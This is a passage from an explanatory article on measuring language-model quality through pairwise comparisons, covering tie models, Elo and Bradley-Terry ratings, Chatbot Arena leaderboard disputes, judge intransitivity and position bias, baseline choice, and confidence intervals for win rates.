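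The treatment of ties can change the rating gap a great deal. In the earlier invented example of 40 wins, 50 ties and 10 losses, counting each tie as half a win puts the candidate 108 Elo points ahead. Under Davidson's model, the odds of a win over a loss are exp(d), so for this single pair d is ln(40/10) and the lead is 241 points. The half-win rule gives a smaller lead because the many ties pull the win rate toward 50%, whereas in Davidson's model they reflect the judge's tendency to declare ties.

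The better reading depends on why judges declare draws. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three datasets from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% of verdicts were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective, but hardly more likely between models with similar ratings. Skipping rating updates after draws made the ratings slightly better at predicting later verdicts, with a relative gain of 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for an online version of Bradley-Terry.

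These gains are small, but the evidence counts against treating each tie as a sign that two models are equally good. That evidence is less of a problem for Davidson's model, which also makes ties only slightly more common between close rivals. If equal models tie 35% of the time, models 200 Elo points apart should still tie about 31.5% of the time. But Davidson's model can't account for differences between questions, because it uses a single ν for easy and hard ones.

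### Ratings depend on the pool and the judge

A rating depends on a pool of models instead of one baseline. A rating of 1200 means nothing until the reader knows what the other models scored, and like a win rate, it doesn't show whether the answers are good.

People's relative and absolute verdicts can diverge. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of voters who said that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Relative verdicts were therefore steadier, which is a good argument for ratings, but ratings would not have shown that voters were increasingly dissatisfied with both answers.

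The same paper estimates that a typical model from the August 2024 votes would score 78% against one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 Elo points. Despite this improvement, the share of all votes marked "both are bad" changed little, from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end.

A pool also changes as models retire. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models on Chatbot Arena had almost stopped receiving votes, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. To show why this could matter, they simulated four models on two kinds of task, with votes gradually shifting from the first kind to the second. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the final ranking, because D's record then came almost entirely from the first kind, which suited its rivals.

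Retirement doesn't always distort ratings this badly, since the simulation relied on a dramatic reversal. In a real case from 2023, LMSYS rated the retired GPT-4-0314 at 1201, 49 points above its successor, although it had never been compared with the newest models. LMSYS brought it back, and its performance held up after 1,000 new votes.

A larger pool doesn't correct the judge's mistakes either. If a judge prefers long answers, models that write longer answers get higher ratings whatever the pool size, unless the fit includes style controls like those described in the previous section. Judge errors also limit rating gaps, just as they cap win rates. If the judge reverses 10% of its verdicts, direct comparisons can't show a gap of more than about 382 Elo points.

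Training on a pool's prompts can also raise a model's standing without making it better in general. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. On Arena-Hard, the win rate over Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Scores on MMLU, a test with known answers, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

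The paper describes the first change as a 112% gain, but that percentage depends on the baseline. The model gained about 204 Elo points. Against a baseline it had originally matched, the same improvement would have raised its win rate from 50% to 76%, a relative gain of 53%. Arena objects that Arena-Hard, which uses 500 fixed prompts and an automatic judge, can't show what would happen on the live site. That is a fair limit on the claim, but the experiment still gives good reason to expect some benefit there.

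### The dispute over private variants

The best-known criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is that developers could test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, publish the best one's result and keep the others private. Chatbot Arena lets developers test unreleased models under false names. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues asked anonymous models who had made them, and attributed 27 to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten to Google.

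As with the several versions of MixDPO, luck makes the highest of several scores too high on average, even if the models are identical. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. The paper's simulation suggests much bigger effects, but the paper reports them inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

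Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It argues in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the disputed simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose, and that this choice determines the result. In Arena's own simulation, which used real votes and identical models, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

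Arena is probably right about how much luck can raise a rating. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical models would then be rated about 14 points too high on average, close to Arena's figure. For the best of ten variants to gain 100 points, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance would produce with that many votes.

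The bias shrinks as new votes arrive, although Arena says it disappears. If the site pools old and new votes equally, 3,000 new votes would only halve a bias that arose from the first 3,000. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena planned to label the model's score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

Real differences between variants are harder to dismiss. The note says that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model to use, since the published variant does please these voters more, but it is a problem for someone comparing the developers' methods, because one score may be the best of 27 attempts and another the only attempt. A variant chosen to please Arena's voters may also do worse elsewhere.

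The paper had several co-authors from Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. Singh, Nan and colleagues kept the private-testing finding in their later conference slides. The evidence for their main recommendation, that developers should disclose every variant they test, is stronger than the evidence for the 100-point figure. A ten-point bonus raises the expected win rate in an even match by only 1.4 percentage points, but it can easily change the order at the top of a crowded leaderboard.

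### Cheaper comparisons and strengths that vary by topic

Comparing every pair of models on every prompt requires many verdicts, so recent methods prioritize the most useful comparisons. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi et al., 2026) uses a sorting algorithm to choose which two models to compare next. For each pair, a language model predicts which prompts will give the clearest human verdicts, and the evaluator collects verdicts until one model is convincingly ahead.

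The stopping rule can be described as two imaginary gamblers, each backing one of the models. Each starts with one unit and stakes part of their money on every verdict, and the procedure stops when either has 20 units. A gambler who backs the worse model has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The payouts correct for how the prompts are selected, so bad predictions increase the number of verdicts needed but don't raise this error rate.

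The method produced good rankings with about 7–22% of the full evaluation budget. Most of the saving comes from pairs in which one model is clearly stronger and from prompts that separate the models well. By the paper's formula, a pair in which one model wins 75% of the time needs roughly 23 verdicts, before any gain from choosing prompts, while a 55–45 pair needs about 600. The method therefore saves little when comparing two similar alignment methods. It also ranks the models without rating them, so readers don't learn how far apart they are.

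Another line of work drops the assumption that each model has only one strength. *Before the Action* shows why this is needed. It enters its reference answers in the tournament as an anonymous competitor instead of using them as the baseline. The reference came second of 16 entrants on safety investigations but ninth on social science, so a win rate over it would have meant something quite different on each topic. Its single overall rating, which put it fourth, does not show this difference.

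Li and colleagues give each model a separate strength for every topic. The probability that one model beats another on a coding question then depends only on the difference between their coding strengths. With 50 models and 20 topics, this requires nearly 1,000 numbers, and many combinations of model and topic have few votes. The researchers therefore assume that a few underlying abilities, such as reasoning or skill with languages, account for most of the variation. With two abilities, about 135 numbers are enough, and votes on one topic help estimate strengths on another.

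The method also gives confidence intervals for quantities such as the gap between two models on one topic or a model's average win probability against a chosen group of opponents. But if the assumption about shared abilities is wrong, a model with an unusual talent may get a rating that reflects what similar models can do.

The fit sets the average strength on each topic to zero, so topic strengths are relative too. A model with a strength of 0.8 on coding and 0.3 on poetry is further ahead of the pool on coding, but its poems could still be better than its code.

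## When the ranking depends on the baseline

If a single number could describe each model's strength, changing the baseline would change every win rate but not the order of the candidates. Real models are better at some tasks than at others, so two baselines can produce opposite rankings of the same candidates, even with a perfect judge and unlimited prompts.

### A coder and a writer as baselines

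In this invented example, half the prompts ask for code and half for stories, and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly within each half. Candidate A has a strength of 2 on code and 0 on stories, while candidate B has 0 on code and 2 on stories. The "coder" baseline has a strength of 2 on code and −2 on stories, and the "writer" baseline has −2 on code and 2 on stories.

| Comparison | Code | Stories | All prompts |
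|---|---|---|---|
| A against the coder | 50% | 88% | 69% |
| B against the coder | 12% | 98% | 55% |
| A against the writer | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| B against the writer | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| A against B | 88% | 12% | 50% |

A leads by 14 points with one baseline and trails by 14 with the other. The coder's stories are so poor that both candidates win most of the story prompts, so the order depends mainly on the code prompts. With the writer as the baseline, both win most of the code prompts and the story prompts determine the order. The evaluator chose an even mix of prompts, but the baseline changed how much each half affected the ranking.

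With equal numbers of three kinds of prompt, three models can form a cycle. Suppose X is best at code, followed by Y and then Z. On stories the order is Y, Z, X, and on mathematics it is Z, X, Y. If the better model always wins, X beats Y on two thirds of the prompts, Y beats Z on two thirds, and Z beats X on two thirds. X therefore ranks first when Y is the baseline, Y ranks first when Z is, and Z ranks first when X is. Condorcet studied such cycles in voting in 1785, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) notes that they are common when the options are nearly equal.

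### Random error and cycles on a single prompt

Chance can also produce a similar reversal. With 800 prompts, the standard error of A's 14-point lead is about 2.4 points, so chance can't explain that lead, but it could easily reverse a lead of one or two points. A reversal caused by chance should disappear with more prompts, while the one between A and B would remain.

The other is a judge that contradicts itself on one prompt, preferring A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. The judge never does this in either invented example. Sorting the prompts by type would explain the reversals in those examples, but it can't remove a cycle on a single prompt.

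A classical measure of such cycles is Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (number of cyclic triples) / (largest possible number).

The coefficient ζ is 1 when a judge's verdicts fit a single order and 0 when they are as cyclic as possible. Suppose a judge compares every pair of five answers, and the answers win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons (invented numbers). Three of the ten triples must be cycles. The maximum for five answers is five, so ζ is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples on average.

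*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that ζ can't detect instability between runs. A judge that made up a new random order each time would still score a perfect 1 on every run. In the paper's experiments, language models decided which homeless households and emergency patients should get help first. Llama's verdicts contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. An evaluator judging whether a ranking is reliable should therefore check both for cycles and for stability between runs.

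### An experiment with 20 models

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of this problem in alignment evaluation. The researchers took 20 models' stored answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. They ran each judge four times on each pair of answers, twice in each order, and averaged the results.

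Each result is a probability. Let φ_AB be the judge's average probability of preferring A's answer to B's on one instruction. The researchers treat values from 0.475 to 0.525 as ties. For any three models, their simpler measure is

share of intransitive cases = instructions with conflicting preferences / all instructions.

Conflicts include outright cycles, but also cases such as A beating B and B beating C while A only ties with C.

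This measure treats a near miss and a complete reversal alike, so they added a graded one. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict each preference from the other two. With s_AC and s_BC as the log-odds of φ_AC and φ_BC, the prediction for A against B is

φ̂_AB = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_AC − s_BC))).

(The paper omits the minus sign, apparently by mistake.) If the judge prefers A to C with a probability of 0.80 and B to C with 0.60, it should prefer A to B with 0.73. A result of 0.65 would be a small deviation and 0.20 a large one. The graded measure is the average deviation over the three pairs and all instructions:

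deviation = average of [D(φ_AB, φ̂_AB) + D(φ_BC, φ̂_BC) + D(φ_AC, φ̂_AC)] / 3.

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.

The researchers chose four trios of models with different gaps in ability.

| Trio | GPT-4 Turbo: intransitive share | GPT-4 Turbo: deviation | GPT-3.5 Turbo: intransitive share | GPT-3.5 Turbo: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
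| Three models far apart | 4.0% | 0.112 | 21.4% | 0.265 |
| One strong, two close together | 6.0% | 0.134 | 22.5% | 0.259 |
| Two close together, one weak | 4.0% | 0.122 | 22.9% | 0.263 |
| Three closely matched models | 8.5% | 0.143 | 20.9% | 0.263 |

GPT-4 Turbo's judgments contradicted each other most on the closely matched trio. Across all possible trios of the 20 models, both measures of its inconsistency were also highest where the gaps in ability were smallest. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about equally badly everywhere, probably because it could hardly tell good answers from bad ones.

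Most of these conflicts depend on how the researchers define a tie. When they removed the tie band, GPT-4 Turbo's shares fell to between 0.2% and 2.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's to between 0.2% and 2.0%. By that count, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker judge, looks no worse, although its graded deviation is still about twice as high. Its shares may be low because it relied on other biases, such as a preference for long answers. A judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, so consistency alone doesn't make a judge good.

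Position bias also played a large part. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among the three closely matched models conflicted on 68 instructions. On 67 of these, swapping the order of the answers changed the preferred model in at least one of the three pairs. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's criteria can also shift between comparisons, as in rock-paper-scissors, but a single case is weak evidence for this.

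They tried several prompts on the same trio. Giving the judge a checklist for each instruction reduced the conflicts only from 68 to 64. Asking it to reason before answering made its verdicts less sensitive to order but raised the conflicts to 153. The tie band may partly explain this increase, because reasoning tends to make a judge more certain of each verdict, and opposite verdicts in the two orders would then average almost exactly 0.5.

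### The rankings that changed

The researchers then calculated whole-model win rates for every pair, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Their main example compares GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo itself.

| Baseline | GPT-4o's win rate | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 68% | 67% | GPT-4o |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 72% | GPT-4 Turbo |

GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were roughly level in direct comparisons. If a single scale fitted all three models, GPT-4 Turbo should have matched GPT-4o's 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 72%. This is good evidence that the preferences don't fit one scale exactly. It is weaker evidence that the ranking reverses, because GPT-4o's one-point lead is well within sampling error and GPT-4 Turbo was judging its own answers.

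The full matrix of win rates contains a larger reversal. Claude 2 leads WizardLM-70B by 34% to 30% when the baseline is Yi-34B, but trails by 32% to 35% when it is Claude 3 Sonnet. Of the 18 possible baselines other than these two models, only three put Claude 2 behind: Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and, by one point, Mistral Large. The newer Claude models may be better at the same things Claude 2 is good at, which would leave it few prompts to win against them. But a search through so many pairs and baselines will turn up some striking reversals by luck.

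Using each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn gives 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all of them, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. These figures exaggerate the differences between rankings, because swapping two neighbours changes two positions. Four separate swaps would reduce the agreement between two rankings to 60%, although they would reverse the order of only four of the 190 pairs of models.

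However, Xu and colleagues found no outright cycle between whole models when they averaged both orders. When they instead used one random call per comparison, a cycle appeared between Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus, whose averaged win rates against each other were all within about a percentage point of 50%.

The ranking can depend on the baseline even when there are no cycles, as in the coder and writer example, where A and B tie, both beat the two baselines, and the baselines tie with each other. For every baseline to give the same order, the sizes of the preferences have to be compatible as well as their directions.

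### Round-robin and Swiss-style tournaments

The researchers' first remedy is a round-robin tournament among all the models, rated with a Bradley-Terry fit, so that the ranking doesn't depend on a single opponent. In the invented example, this would rate A and B equally, which fits their 50% record against each other. But it would also predict that each wins 62% of the time against either baseline, when each actually wins 69% against one and 55% against the other.

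Twenty models make 190 pairs. With 805 instructions and four judge calls per comparison, evaluating every pair takes 611,800 calls, about ten times as many as with one baseline. Adding a model to a leaderboard of M models means comparing it with M opponents instead of one.

A Swiss-style tournament reduces this to about log2(M) opponents. It works as follows:

1. The new model faces a random model from the leaderboard on all the instructions.
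2. A Bradley-Terry fit estimates its strength.
3. It faces the model with the closest estimated strength among those it hasn't met, and the fit runs again.
4. This repeats until the new model has faced log2(M) opponents, rounded up.

Adding a model to a leaderboard of 100 models requires comparing it with seven of them. Building the 20-model ranking this way takes 65 pairings instead of 190 because the method skips most of the lopsided ones.

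To see whether tournaments produce better rankings, the researchers compared the results with Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking.

| Ranking | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the wrong order, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin, raw | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

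With length control, the round robin corrects a net four pairs but takes ten times as many judge calls. Length control alone corrects 18 pairs and needs no extra calls. In tests without length control on random subsets of the 20 models, the Swiss-style tournament did almost as well as the round robin, so it is the more efficient option.

Some of the gain may come from replacing AlpacaEval's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which was near the top of the 20 models. Very strong baselines tend to separate candidates poorly. In a rough check using the published matrix, without length control, ranking the models against GPT-4-0314, Qwen1.5-72B or Claude 2 alone puts between 27 and 34 pairs in the wrong order, depending on the baseline and on how ties in the rounded figures are broken. The full round robin gets 30 wrong. On this evidence, a well-chosen single baseline matches human voters about as well as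 a round robin does.

### How far averaging helps

Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges violate transitivity on individual prompts, but argue that a single baseline is still good enough for practical use when hundreds of verdicts are averaged. Their data mostly support this. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from an average baseline had a Kendall correlation of 0.901 with the all-pairs ranking, so the two rankings ordered about 11 of 231 pairs differently.

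Averaging over many prompts reduces random error and the effect of cycles that point in different directions on different prompts, but it can't remove a difference that recurs on every prompt of a certain type. With ten times as many prompts, A would still score 69% against the coder and B would still score 55%. A single baseline is therefore much easier to defend when the models differ mainly in overall quality than when one is a code specialist and the other a general assistant.

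The number of verdicts required also matters less when there are few candidates. With three models and no natural baseline among them, comparing all three pairs takes as many verdicts as comparing each model with an outside baseline, so there is no reason to use one.

### Intransitivity in newer judges

Studies of newer judges find few outright cycles. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models, including GPT-5.4 mini, compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. The rate of outright cycles was 0.0% for every judge on both sets. Zarei and colleagues, whose judges included GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, found cycles in at most 1.7% of the trios of summaries that a judge had ranked consistently in both orders. But in the worst conditions fewer than 165 of 800 trios qualified, and zero cycles in 117 trios is compatible with a true rate of about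 2.5%.

Cycles can affect many documents even when the average violation rate is low. Gupta and Kumar found average violation rates of only 0.8% to 4.1% when judges compared summaries, but 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one three-way cycle because each document has many trios of summaries.

Contradictions that involve ties are much more common. In Brocai and Becker's data, between 3.6% and 29.3% of trios had A tying with B and B tying with C, but A not tying with C. A judge can produce this pattern without making a mistake. If it detects only quality differences of three points or more, it will call responses with quality scores of 50 and 52 a tie, and 52 and 54 a tie, but correctly prefer 54 to 50.

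*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) also traced most violations to ties. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.2% of the sets of answers tested contained a violation. This fell to 4.4% when the researchers added up the judge's probability of each outcome (win, tie or loss) across both orders and took the most likely one. Much of the apparent intransitivity therefore came from recording every disagreement between the two orders as a tie.

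Even strong judges have difficulty with closely matched answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave 13 judges six answers to each of 650 questions, which makes 30 pairwise verdicts per question when both orders count. They calculated the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

| Judge | Answers from six different models | Six answers from one model |
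|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Human annotators | 2.2 | 6.5 |

Most of these changes resolve conflicts between the two presentation orders rather than cycles. On the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave incompatible verdicts in the two orders on 25% of the 15 pairs, which alone requires at least 3.75 changes and leaves about 0.3 for intransitivity. Having the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair reduced the violations by 11%, which suggests that shifting criteria cause some of them. The human figures come from a sample of 50 questions, with different people judging the two orders, so they partly measure disagreement between people.

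A judge's rate of intransitivity is also a poor predictor of the quality of its rankings. Brocai and Becker found a correlation of −0.61 between the two, but with only 12 data points it was not statistically significant. Consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90. A small Gemma model reversed most of its verdicts when the order of the texts changed, but still ranked them about as well as GPT-5.4 nano.

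Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, propose a stricter remedy. They reword each prompt several times, discard the versions on which the judge's verdicts contain too many cycles, and fit a Bradley-Terry or similar model to the rest. This should make the ranking more stable, but it may discard the prompts on which the models are closest. It also wouldn't fix the reversal between A and B, since the verdicts on them contain no cycles.

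### When one ranking is the wrong summary

Huang and colleagues observe that evaluators often want the best model for a particular use rather than a universal ranking. In the coder and writer example, A and B tie overall, but a company whose requests are 80% code and 20% stories would prefer A's answers 73% of the time, and a publisher with the opposite mix would prefer B's equally often. They could not learn this from a better baseline or a full tournament on the original prompts. They need A's win rates against B on each task, 88% on code and 12% on stories, or at least a separate ranking for each.

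A single ranking is most misleading when the leader changes with the type of prompt and the differences are too large to be noise. If the same model leads on every type, an overall ranking loses little information. Evaluators should choose the types based on the intended use and fix them before anyone sees the results, because an evaluator who tries enough ways of dividing the prompts will eventually find one that lets a favoured model win.

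Ranking models separately by prompt type also requires enough prompts of each type. Splitting 800 prompts equally among eight types leaves 100 per type, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about five points. An evaluator who can't add more prompts would do better to use two or three broad types than to publish eight rankings that are mostly noise.

If a cycle between whole models persists when tested on more prompts and in both answer orders, a table of direct win rates can represent it, but a ranking can't. Someone choosing between two of the models needs only the table's entry for that pair.

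## How to report a comparative gain

A win rate is useful to readers only if they can tell what the candidate beat and whether chance could explain the gain. Many papers don't provide enough information for either. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 53 headline gains reported as win rates, with a median of 7.0 percentage points, and estimated the smallest difference that such an evaluation can distinguish from noise. With one judge, that difference was 10.1 points on 500 prompts (the size of the first Arena-Hard) and 9.8 points on AlpacaEval's 805, so 37 of the 53 gains (70%) were too small to detect. With two judges, the thresholds fell to 7.5 and 7.1 points, and 27 gains (51%) were still too small.

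To find out what papers disclose, Anand searched for relevant work from 2024 to 2026, found 628 papers and drew a random sample of 320. Anand used a language model to answer questions about each sampled paper and required it to quote evidence for each answer. Of the 312 papers it processed successfully, 227 used a judge to compare systems.

| What the paper discloses | Share of papers |
|---|---|
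| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of prompts | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether anyone repeated the evaluation | 19.8% |
| How the evaluation controlled for answer order | 15.9% |

A person checked 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers and found that 16.7% mentioned repetition, close to the model's 20.0% for the same papers. The figure for judge versions is much less certain, because the person accepted vaguer descriptions and counted 73% of the papers.

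### How far to trust the 70%

Anand's threshold comes from a small experiment. Twelve systems, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, answered 24 prompts, and four judges compared each answer with one from GPT-4o mini. Each judge made every comparison twice in each order, which produced 4,608 verdicts in total. After Anand removed incomplete data, 11 systems and 19 prompts remained.

The smallest detectable difference between two systems is

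1.96 × √(2V),

where V is the error variance of one system's win rate. Part of V shrinks as the evaluator adds prompts. The rest reflects judges' disagreements about particular systems and shrinks only with more judges. Anand estimates this second part at 0.0011 for a single judge, so even with unlimited prompts the threshold would be 1.96 × √0.0022, or 9.2 points. Almost all of the 9.8-point threshold therefore comes from disagreement between judges, although Anand attributes it to the limited number of prompts.

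The 70% figure thus applies to the claim that the gain would hold up with a different judge. A paper that claims only that one particular judge prefers its model needs a smaller gain, about 4 points on 500 prompts by the same estimates.

The estimate of 0.0011 is also imprecise. When Anand analysed each answer order separately, the estimates were 0.0003 and 0.0008, which would lower the threshold on 500 prompts to roughly 7 or 9 points. And the experiment used its own prompts, judges and baseline, while the 53 claims came from many different evaluations. It is safer to conclude that many published gains are close to the noise level than to rely on the exact percentage.

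Anand also reports a "ceiling" of 0.986, which is a limit on reliability, not a sign that win rates cluster near 100%. With one judge and unlimited prompts, 98.6% of the variation in measured win rates would reflect differences between the systems, and the rest would reflect that judge's preferences. This is compatible with a 9-point threshold because the systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, and a judge can reliably separate systems that far apart but still fail to separate two that differ by 7 points.

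### The advantage of being shown first

In the same experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first rather than second. Anand points out that this difference is larger than the median published gain.

That comparison somewhat overstates the problem. A candidate that always goes first gains only about half of the 8.6 points over an evaluation that balances the two orders. If every candidate goes first against the same baseline, the part of the advantage they share also cancels in the difference between two win rates. But the advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. By these figures, using a single order would typically distort the difference between two systems by about 5 points, although some of the variation is probably noise from the small sample.

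Evaluators can't correct for position bias by subtracting a known amount for each judge, because even the direction of the bias changes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, its verdict depended on the order for 329 pairs, and in 273 of those it chose the second summary both times. On the same data, the order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's on 142.

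The layout of the judge's prompt also affects its verdicts. Zarei and colleagues showed each judge an article and two summaries of similar length, and required it to pick a winner. Swapping the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs when the article came first, but on only 7% when the article came last.

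Allowing ties doesn't reliably help. In six of the eight combinations, it increased the share of pairs on which the two orders gave different results. When Zarei and colleagues had the judge assess each quality, such as coherence, separately, allowing ties and requiring a written analysis first reduced these disagreements by 44% to 65%. But the judge then chose the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and the study had no human verdicts to show whether its many ties were justified.

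Randomizing the order of the two responses for each prompt removes position bias on average and requires no extra judge calls. Judging each pair in both orders is better because it also removes the noise from random ordering and shows how many verdicts depend on order, but it doubles the number of calls.

### Choosing the baseline

Don-Yehiya and colleagues saw several papers use an outside baseline when they didn't need one. They recommend the following procedure:

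1. If the new method has a natural rival, such as an existing method that it modifies, compare the two directly.
2. If there is no natural rival and there are at most three models, compare every pair.
3. If there are more models but nobody needs a full ranking, compare only the pairs that matter to the paper's claims.
4. If a full ranking is necessary, use a baseline of middling strength, check on a small sample that it separates the candidates, and report its share of informative prompts.

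A paper might present a new training method along with a cheaper version and an enhanced version. The evaluator can compare the new method with the standard one, the enhanced version with the new method, and the cheaper version with either or both. None of these comparisons needs an outside model, and the paper can report each result as a win rate between two named systems.

This procedure works well for deciding which of several methods is best, but it may not show whether any of them is worth using. In Imai and colleagues' experiments, one version of MixDPO scored almost 12 points higher than DPO but only matched the model both had started from. A paper on a new training method should therefore also report a comparison with the starting model.

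### One gain tested in two ways

Suppose two methods, A and B, are each compared with a weak baseline on the same 500 prompts (invented numbers, with no ties).

| | B beats the baseline | B loses to the baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats the baseline | 430 | 30 | 460 |
| A loses to the baseline | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

A's win rate is 92.0% and B's is 91.0%. To find out whether chance could explain the difference of 1.0 point, we can use formulas from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Let d_i be A's result minus B's result on prompt i, so that d_i is 1 on the 30 prompts where only A won, −1 on the 25 where only B won, and 0 on the other 445. If d̄ is the average of these differences and n the number of prompts, the standard error is

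SE = √( sum of (d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ) = 1.5 points.

The 95% confidence interval, the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −1.9 to 3.9 points, so B could easily be the better method.

This is a paired test, since it compares the two methods prompt by prompt. Without the verdicts for each prompt, a reader would have to combine the two win rates' separate standard errors:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 1.8 points.

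The paired figure is smaller because A and B tend to win and lose on the same prompts, and the paired formula removes that shared variation.

Now suppose the judge compares A's answers directly with B's, and A wins on 285 prompts and loses on 215. A's win rate p is 57.0%, with a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.57 × 0.43 / 500) = 2.2 points.

The 95% interval is 52.7% to 61.3% (57.0% plus or minus 4.3 points). It excludes 50%, which is good evidence that the judge prefers A's answers to B's.

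The direct comparison has a larger standard error, but it detects the difference between the methods because the difference it measures is much larger. Against the weak baseline, the methods had different results on 55 prompts, and A had a net lead of five. If the methods were equally good, chance would typically produce a lead of about √55, or 7.4 prompts. In the direct comparison, all 500 prompts counted and A led by 70, while chance would typically produce a lead of about √500, or 22.

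The direct comparison also tests the two methods on the 430 prompts where both beat the baseline, which told us nothing before.

The two results are consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a method that beats B 57% of the time should score about 2.1 points higher than B against this baseline, and that gap is well inside the interval of −1.9 to 3.9. The evaluator would need about 2,000 prompts to detect a gap of that size reliably, compared with about 400 for the direct comparison.

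### Intervals with ties, repeated verdicts and several training runs

The formula √(p(1 − p) / n) assumes one verdict per prompt and no ties. Suppose the judge is run again with A's and B's answers in the opposite order, and its verdict changes on 80 of the 500 prompts, 40 that A had won and 40 that B had won. If those 80 prompts are scored as ties, A has 245 wins, 80 ties and 175 losses. Counting each tie as half a win, A's win rate is still 57.0%.

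An evaluator should give each prompt a single score of 1, 0.5 or 0 and calculate the standard error from the spread of those 500 scores. The result is 2.0 points, for an interval of 53.0% to 61.0%. Treating the 1,000 verdicts as independent would give 1.6 points, which is too small because two verdicts on the same answers are not separate evidence.

Related prompts, such as one question asked in ten languages, cause the same problem. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for similar results within a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Miller also advises against lowering a model's sampling temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the model under test. It is better to generate several answers per prompt and average their results. For three or more models, *Statistical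 Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test.

An evaluator who repeats judge calls should check that each call produces a new response. In Anand's main experiment, 99.8% of the repeated calls at first returned a stored copy of the earlier response, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

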